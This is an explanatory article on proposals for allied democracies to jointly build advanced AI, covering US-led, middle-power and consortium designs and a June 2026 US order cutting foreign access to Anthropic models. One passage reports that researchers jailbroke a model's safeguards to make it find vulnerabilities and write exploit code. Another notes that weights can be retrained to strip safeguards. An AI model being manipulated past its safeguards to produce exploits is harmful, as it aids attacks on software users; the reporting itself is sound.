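# Proposals for a joint advanced-AI project among allied democracies

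## What is a joint advanced-AI project, and why do allied democracies discuss one?

A joint advanced-AI project is a programme in which several governments build a highly capable AI system together and share control over it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee the project. Several of the proposals aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work. Researchers and think tanks have proposed versions of the project since 2023, some for the United States and its democratic allies, others for those allies without the United States.

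Allied democracies discuss a joint advanced-AI project mainly because of cost and dependence. Few states could pay to train the best models alone, and the companies that train them are based in two countries, the United States and China. In June 2026, the US government ordered an American company to deny all foreigners access to its newest models, which showed the risk of depending on another country's companies.

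### Models, weights and chips

A frontier model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Developers produce one through a training run, a single very large computation on many thousands of specialised chips. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A January 2025 Biden administration rule to control exports of the most advanced models set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. "Compute" means the chips and the processing they deliver. Analysts often measure a stock of compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance.

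Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. The training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and they contain whatever the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers and uses the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can therefore run the model for any purpose. They can also train it further to remove its safeguards or change whose instructions it follows.

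Copying a model is far easier than making one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the model. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 35 of them could hold one working copy. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot lets others download the file. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that anyone with the compute can then run it independently of the developer.

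Most users of American frontier models have neither the model weights nor the chips to run them. They send text over the internet to a data centre, which sends back an answer. The developer, or a government with authority over it, can end that service at any moment.

### Building together, making rules together, buying access

In joint development, the members jointly build and hold a model. Governments can also cooperate on AI in looser ways, which participants in public debate often confuse with a joint project.

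One is joint rule-making, where states agree on tests and standards while companies go on building. At the June 2026 summit of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, OpenAI head Sam Altman called for an "international forum" to set accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of risks (Newsday, 2026). The forum would not own a model. Another is access, where a government or company negotiates the right to use somebody else's model. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Union negotiated an agreement with Anthropic in early June 2026 to let ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, use the model Mythos 5, but within days the US government had closed that model to all foreign nationals.

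The fullest case for paying for development instead is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 authors including the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It addresses middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", meaning states with substantial AI talent, money or industry that cannot sustain frontier development alone. (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines the group differently, as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have a market, regional influence or regulation that gives them some influence over how models are deployed.) According to the memo, bridge powers that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on the producing state, which can take their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they hold back, they fall behind in productivity,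 science and military strength.

Proponents favour pooling because training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can bear its own share. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Ten members splitting the 2028 bill evenly would each pay $660 million for the run and about $2 billion for the cluster. These sums are large for a research programme but small for a defence budget, and members would have to pay again for the next model to stay at the frontier.

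The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition could pool land, power generation, capital and supply chains.

A cheaper option is to run open-weight models domestically. Abecassis and colleagues reject it because these models trail the closed ones and because the states that produce them may stop their release once they become dangerous enough. Their estimates of the lag vary, from more than six months in one place to three months for some capabilities in another. Newer evidence supports the claim that open models lag, at least in cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government testers had the open-weight model Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, the ability to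 run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. K3 completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance from them.

### The export-control order of June 2026

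When the 29 authors listed a full cut-off among the dangers of dependency, it was a hypothetical. It stopped being one seven months later.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the general public and had heavy safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners who use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Three days later, a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered citizens of allied states and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the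 same day, announced that the company was shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans. The company later explained that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

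A narrower problem prompted the government to act. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had first asked Anthropic to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined.

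Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could reproduce the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but the government's later conduct is consistent with it. Commerce withdrew the controls in under three weeks, after Anthropic had added a filter against the technique and promised closer cooperation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. If they were right, hospitals and companies in allied countries lost a tool because of a domestic US dispute.

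The order's legal basis was weak, or at least new. Export controls had long covered goods and technical information that leave a country. Someone who queries a model over the internet receives neither the software nor the weights, and the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was still considering a bill to grant the power that Lutnick's letter relied on. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the order took effect immediately, and these legal arguments came too late to help foreign users in June.

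Access came back in stages, and published accounts disagree about the dates. Statements by the company and the government settle them:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic shuts both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays off |
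| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide |

The German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June, but Anthropic says the government approved it on 26 June, the date also given in the government's approval letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some reports put the return of Fable 5 on 18 or 19 June, but Tech Jack Solutions, a website that had published this claim, withdrew it as unsubstantiated. Lutnick wrote in a post, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that the controls in the letter of 12 June "are withdrawn". The public version had been unavailable for nineteen days.

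The allies could learn as much from the order in which access returned as from the shutdown itself. Mythos 5, the version for cyber defence, went first to American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to its other partners, including foreign ones. In a letter quoted in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

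### How the allies reacted

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney was among the first to respond, saying on 14 June that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). He blamed nobody for the order, but said Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. The European Commission's spokesman objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, and said the episode further illustrated why Europe needs technological sovereignty (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). In Britain, former security minister Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost the model overnight.

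At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Macron of France called the American measure "strictly nationalist", but granted that it was good for Washington to recognise the danger of frontier models. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was milder and hoped for "intensive co-ordination" with the Americans, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which Stargardter describes in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. It would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models. Macron argued to Washington that nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment. He also announced more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

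Joint development was a minority response among the European reactions collected in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the politicians quoted wanted European or national models, often from the French company Mistral. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, went further and urged the EU to pool compute in a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether closing the gap is worth the cost if European models trail by only a few percentage points. She preferred smaller, more efficient models and alliances among like-minded countries.

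Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone was enough for Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the motive for a joint AI project well, but it is less useful for judging whether one would work. Galileo's builders had a fairly steady target in GPS, while the cost of leading-edge AI, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year. They judge that dependent states cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but they still recommend pooled regional capability as one of several layers of protection.

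The June order also matters for joint projects that would include the United States. It applied to Anthropic's foreign staff inside the country, so a US laboratory with British or Japanese researchers could receive the same order, unless its founding agreement ruled that out and the US government honoured the agreement.

### Four questions for any design

A Fable 5 customer in Toronto had few rights to the model beyond those in a contract. Anthropic owned the model and held its weights, American companies sold access to it, and the Commerce Department could overrule them all. A joint project has to divide these powers among its members, and each proposal can be read as a set of answers to four questions.

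A joint project could be owned by an organisation set up by treaty, a company in which states hold shares, or private firms under public direction. The form of ownership usually determines who takes the profits. The chips that supply the compute may belong to members or to a cloud company, but in either case the police and courts of the state that hosts them have power over the building. Weight custody is the arrangement that determines who stores the model's weights, who can unlock them and who can copy them. Members may vote on what to train, when to release it and whose instructions the model follows, with one vote each or votes in proportion to what they pay.

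A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a state could own a fifth of a project, pay a fifth of its costs and have a fifth of the votes, but still lose access to the model overnight if the only copy of the weights were in another member's data centre.

The proposals fall into four main families, which overlap because some are named for their members and others for their legal form. In US-led proposals, such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the United States heads a partnership with allied governments and private companies that share the cost. Middle-power proposals leave out the United States and pool the resources of states such as Canada, Japan, Britain and the members of the EU. CERN-style proposals are modelled on the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which many governments fund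 together. The fourth family would give one consortium a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a single secure facility develop advanced AI, with a worldwide ban on anyone else's training runs above a set size.

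## What would a project led by the United States look like?

The companies that train the best Western models are American or, like Google DeepMind in London, belong to an American group. A project that includes the United States could start with these companies' staff, models and data centres, so proposals usually give the US government the leading role. The proposals differ in purpose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants democracies to reach superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) before China does. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that allies and companies share the cost and the risk under American direction. The philosopher William MacAskill wants to prevent any one country, including the United States, from controlling the result.

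### Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than their supervisors. The company dismissed him in spring 2024, which he says came after he sent the board a memo about security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a state project to build superintelligence, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

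*IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. It compares the resulting gap with that in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000. A dictator with such a lead could dominate other states and make his rule at home permanent. The chapter concludes that democracies should build superintelligence first, and by a wide margin. A project two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure that it controls its systems, while one only two months ahead would probably keep racing.

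Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty with China fanciful. He argues that by the time both governments took AI seriously enough to sign one, they would also believe that a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, and each would fear that the other was about to race ahead.

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, proposes an alliance with two circles. The inner circle would build superintelligence. It would include Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their chip industries, and other core democracies for their industrial capacity. Aschenbrenner models it on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them on each other, or on anyone else without mutual consent. States in the outer circle, which could include non-democracies,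 would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain.

The Quebec Agreement is an awkward precedent for the allies. As Belfield points out, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to a project that remained American. The United States kept them out of the project's decisions and refused to share the bomb with them after the war.

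Aschenbrenner presents the path to this alliance more as a forecast than a recommendation. In his forecast, alarm grows with each generation of models until the US government takes charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies that works like a defence contract. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He thinks the government must run the project because companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing the weights, and because no chief executive should command such a weapon. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, replies that the forecast itself makes the dangerous race more likely by describing AI as a matter of national survival.

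*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal blog that its author updated in August, gives Aschenbrenner credit for most of his predictions about computing and electricity. But it finds that his political predictions have not so far come true, with no merger of the labs, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no coalition of democracies. However, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

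The nearest thing to a government project is the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that invoked the Manhattan Project. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects by July 2026. The projects average about $18 million each, and the money is for using AI in science, not for building AGI.

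In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that an accord with industry accompanied the order and that the vice president praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. The administration has adopted Aschenbrenner's vocabulary but left the companies in charge. But his deadline runs to the end of 2028, and he always expected the government to move late and suddenly.

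### Belfield's partnership on the model of the F-35

Aschenbrenner leaves open how far the state would absorb the labs. Belfield, who wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, thinks nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would start a legal and political fight, and the US government has had little practice running industry in recent decades. He proposes a public-private partnership in which governments would provide part of the funding and direction, and companies would do the work for profit. The members would be the United States and allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies could include the chip designer Nvidia and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

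Others had called such a project a "CERN for AI", and Belfield accepts the comparison on cost but not on security. European states pooled money for CERN because particle accelerators had grown too expensive for universities and then for small countries, and AI clusters are becoming too expensive in the same way. But a laboratory like CERN can admit scientists from rival states because particle physics has little military use, while a frontier model is a strategic asset that rivals will try to steal.

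He therefore models the project on a defence programme, the Joint Strike Fighter, which produced the F-35. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and partners including Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the costs. Partners belong to one of three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive, whether their firms can bid for subcontracts and how early they get the aircraft. A similar AI project would give the US government the first and fullest access to each model. The US would also make the decisions after consulting its partners, and would host and guard the data centres.

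The scale is also similar. Belfield puts the fighter's initial cost at $400 billion, roughly what he expects a cluster capable of a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations to cost. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. Delay would hurt an AI project more, because a model that arrives three years late is two or three generations behind, while a fighter is still modern.

Belfield would build the partnership up in five phases:

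1. The members agree on funding, companies and a site. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers will already have bought the current one.
2. A pilot project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. The members get access to the model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members build a bigger cluster for each new generation of chips, about every one to two years. They decide on each round separately.
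4. Remaining private and national projects join. The members would not forbid outside training, but they would steer the most advanced chips to the partnership first and perhaps, for a time, exclusively.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries. China would stay outside, but could verify what the project was doing, much as the United States and Russia have inspected each other's nuclear arsenals.

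The gradual start spares governments from committing hundreds of billions of dollars to an untested organisation. The fourth phase is harder to picture, because by then the American companies would have to give up independent work on frontier AI. Belfield relies on a share of the profits and the companies' need for chips to get them to join.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's design is the most detailed of the three and comes with a draft treaty. He published it in January 2026 in a Forethought research note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. His definition of AGI is strict and requires, among other things, that it work more cheaply than humans at any level of expertise.

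MacAskill thinks most of the gains would come from two features. First, the project should have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. Its members would therefore ban frontier training outside the project. Second, no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. MacAskill trusts a coalition of democracies more than a single democracy because each member would fear the others and insist on checks.

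The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the semiconductor supply chain, which gives them "hard power" in AI. MacAskill concedes that this selection is unjust to most of the world's population but argues that it may be the only feasible one.

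Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, is not among the nine founders. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join. He presumes that the United States would refuse to have China as a founder, so his treaty invites China to join later, along with the EU and very large companies. Taiwan could then invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill 2026), a copy of the note with its footnotes, adds that Taiwan might get its shares at a reduced price in exchange for chip factories.

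Belfield takes the opposite view in both cases, counting Taiwan among the allies and regarding Chinese membership as an unacceptable espionage risk. The US government would probably agree with him on China, and it would have a further reason to object because it could not keep China out on its own under the draft treaty. Excluding a willing applicant would take two thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%.

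Advocates in the United States would first persuade their government to open talks. Before the talks, a small group of other democracies would form a coalition. These founders would agree on terms with the United States before inviting others to join. A smaller group can reach agreement faster, and allies who have already settled on common demands can bargain harder. The first treaty would be provisional, and the members would replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

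MacAskill does not expect governments to take up the proposal in ordinary times. He wants a worked-out plan to be ready if political opinion changes suddenly. The June order shifted opinion among the allies, though few of them called for a joint project. MacAskill has also become more hesitant. He explains in a footnote that he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI systems do what people intend.

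### Why the US government might join, or refuse

Belfield ranks an allied project as less feasible than private development or an American state project. He and MacAskill nevertheless argue that joining would serve American interests, and their first argument is financial.

Allied money is currently a weak inducement. Under MacAskill's plan, the eight other founders would together pay 15% of the cost, or about $3.1 billion of the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading computing cluster of 2028. Investors have promised American companies far more. For example, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced their data-centre programme, Stargate, as a $500 billion plan over four years. The allied share would matter more if a single training run cost $1 trillion, as MacAskill expects by the end of the decade, because 15% would then be $150 billion.

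Talent may matter more. Britain and Canada have many good AI researchers, and MacAskill suspects that foreigners will grow nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States completely dominant. Even American researchers might accept strict security more readily in a shared project. If persuasion failed, the allies could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI. That threat may not worry the US government much, since in June it cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's newest models.

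Chips are the one resource the United States cannot supply alone. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC and firms in Japan and South Korea handle much of the rest of chip production. These countries could give the project priority access to new chips and help expand production if they joined it, but they could withhold equipment or sell it to China if they opposed it.

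The threat has limits, though. Without new machines the Americans would struggle to equip new factories, but the chips already in their data centres would keep working. TSMC, the most important supplier, is in Taiwan, which MacAskill leaves out of the coalition. The East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence against China. Belfield doubts that they could protect themselves if the Americans threatened to leave, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to them.

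The allies could also threaten to build a rival. MacAskill cites Airbus as a precedent. France, Germany, Spain and Britain created it partly to prevent an American monopoly in jet airliners, and it now has most of the market. Belfield calls a rival project "very much a second-best alternative" for the allies but sees some bargaining value in it. Even if it never caught up, it would draw away resources and slow the Americans down relative to China. MacAskill also lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war as possible threats. He admits that such steps are far from today's politics, but thinks governments might consider them if they believed AGI was close and would leave them powerless.

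Every ally also adds people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield answers that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence with the Five Eyes and that its own agencies would guard the project. He also argues that China would have less to fear from a joint project than from a purely American one, and less reason to sabotage it, because an American president who planned a surprise attack with the system would first have to win over several governments and companies in secret.

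MacAskill's best answer to the doubts about the allies' leverage is that they would be asking for little. The United States would host half of the computing power and could decide most questions alone, so even threats that weren't very credible might be enough, as he says they were when Intelsat began. The terms that make the project more acceptable to the United States also make it less valuable to the other members. Their protection would come from a few strong clauses, including switches that would let any founder shut down the data centres, and MacAskill grants that the United States might not accept those.

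Much would depend on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it is about as important as electricity or the internet, the main attraction is sharing the cost, which private investors have made less necessary. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that a year brings decades of progress, they would concede much more for allied help, and the allies would have more reason to carry out their threats. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they will more probably hold the first view or something close to it.

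In 2026 the US government combined the language of the second situation with a policy of acting without partners. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, announces a race for "Super Intelligence" that the country intends to win. The government's policy towards allies is to export the full range of American technology to them, from chips to models to standards. Having allies as willing customers reduces its need for them as partners.

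### The coalition proposed at Évian

The heads of two leading AI companies have asked for a much looser American-led coalition. On 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the leaders to let the United States head a group of countries that would shape international AI rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes this account to people who spoke anonymously to CNBC.

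Amodei wanted the countries to agree on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and components that would exclude China. He also wanted them to cooperate against AI-assisted hacking and bioterrorism. Hassabis called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, three days after warning against depending on one option.

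In this coalition, the companies would keep their models and weights, and the allies would get access on agreed terms. The members would not build or own anything together. The June order showed that such terms need protection from the US government more than from the companies. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose order was still in force, attended the summit with Trump. Unless an agreement also bound the Commerce Department, a member could lose access just as suddenly.

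The companies also had commercial reasons. Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) explains that differing national rules would break up a uniform world market. It advises governments to accept the offer only if they and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. Another is the Basel III capital rules for banks, which national regulators enforce.

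The lunch produced no binding commitments, and the companies went ahead without waiting for the governments. By mid-July Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the US government's role in it (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). In September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, in which foreign governments have no seat.

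## What would a project of middle powers without the United States look like?

If the allies cannot get acceptable terms from the United States, they could build advanced AI without it. That would keep the American government out of the project's decisions, but the members would start without a frontier laboratory, since independent companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere trail the leaders. The proposals differ mainly on what to do with those companies and how close to the frontier the members must get.

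### The Blueprint's dilemma and its way out

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers become dependent if they rely on American or Chinese AI, and weak if they hold back from using it. The most visible risk of dependency is losing access, but the developer's choices about training data and cultural norms also shape every application that others build on its model. Governments are more exposed than companies because a company can change supplier, while citizens cannot take their taxes or schooling elsewhere if the public service runs on a foreign model. If the leading states use AI to speed up AI research, countries that hold back fall further behind each year.

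The memo compares four ways to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | How close to the frontier? | Control over the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | Weak | Low at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Less foreign dependence, but still some | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial; may need foreign owners | High, since each country duplicates infrastructure |
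| Join a multinational partnership | Competitive, if members pool resources and choose well | Strong, with guaranteed access | Shared |

The first three rows describe things that states already do, while the last describes a project that is still only hoped for. Its favourable ratings depend on the claim that the members have enough resources between them. Under the proposal, much of the compute would come from European supercomputers and data centres that already exist or are planned. The proposal also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California years ago, so a partnership could count on far fewer researchers than the number it might "call home".

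The proposed partnership would have five features. It would have a few core sites rather than one per member, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences or other benefits in return. Responsible development would be an explicit goal, partly to attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of AI companies. Appointed managers would run the partnership under the members' oversight, since the search for consensus has slowed some earlier international projects. The partnership would bet on new research directions, such as better reasoning, instead of trying to match American spending.

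Abecassis and colleagues leave the hardest choices to the founding members. They do not name members or sites, or settle how members would get to use a finished model. The founders could license it, run it centrally and give members access, release it openly, or combine these options. The memo assumes licences, but only for illustration.

How members get access to the model largely determines whether the partnership would end the dependence it is meant to end. A member with its own licensed copy of the weights could keep running the model after a quarrel. If a central operator ran it, members would again be sending their questions to a data centre they did not control. Open release would remove their reliance on the operator, but it would also give the model to rivals and criminals and leave the partnership with less to sell.

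### An Airbus for AI

Abecassis and colleagues adapted the memo's table from one in *Airbus for AI*, a policy brief by Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) from the Public AI Network. The original table has rows for national AI laboratories and research consortia, and rates both as uncompetitive with the frontier companies. Tan and colleagues' examples of consortia include the proposals for a "CERN for AI", which they think have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. Abecassis and colleagues replaced these two rows with their own partnership, rated it competitive and cited CERN as a precedent. Presumably their answer to the objection is the partnership's independent management, but they do not say so explicitly.

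Tan and colleagues propose a "Public AI Company" for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Each country would choose a national entity, such as a company like Mistral or Cohere or a public laboratory like Japan's RIKEN. The entities would share compute, a brand and a single product. They would also jointly carry out pre-training, the expensive early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the entities to airlines such as Iberia, which own and fly the aircraft that Airbus builds. Each member would therefore have its own working model, which the Blueprint does not guarantee.

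The company would start small. The brief estimates that ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. Training a $2 billion frontier model would come later, because finding customers is more urgent. In 2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. To keep national politics out of business decisions, the brief would allow no permanent national quotas, and it calls for a plan to close the company if it fails to deliver.

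They acknowledge the limits of the Airbus comparison. The airliner market of the 1960s had few buyers, many of them national airlines, so governments could help to guarantee demand. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people and many businesses, and they release new models every few months. They also compete with free models, which had no equivalent in the airliner market. Tan's own project would add to the supply of free models. In a column carried by the Dhaka Courier, he and Jacob Taylor describe a laboratory that would pre-train a family of open-source base models.

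### Leicht's Moonshot

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, normally advises middle powers against competing with the frontier companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Days after the American order of June 2026, Leicht worked out in *The Moonshot* (2026) what competing with the frontier companies would take. He says readers can treat the essay as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, a demonstration that the idea collapses once spelled out.

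The essay assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the US government controls access to them too erratically for any ally to rely on it. Leicht has argued against both premises, but he thinks the evidence increasingly supports them. If both hold, any strategy short of owning a frontier model is a gamble. He estimates that owning one would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

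No middle power could raise that sum or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has money and industry but lacks a frontier laboratory and the compute to train a model. Canada would bring researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Other countries could pay for a lower level of guaranteed access than members get, without full voting rights.

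Leicht would like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join but doubts that they reliably would. All three want American security guarantees, and their relations with Washington are still good enough that they may prefer a bilateral deal. The United States could also tempt any member to leave by offering data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht thinks Britain is the most likely to get such an offer. He considers it very dangerous to plan around members who are not fully committed and then lose them, so he would have members commit most of their resources in a form they could not withdraw. This caution means the coalition would start without South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chip-making equipment, two of the allies' best means of putting pressure on Washington.

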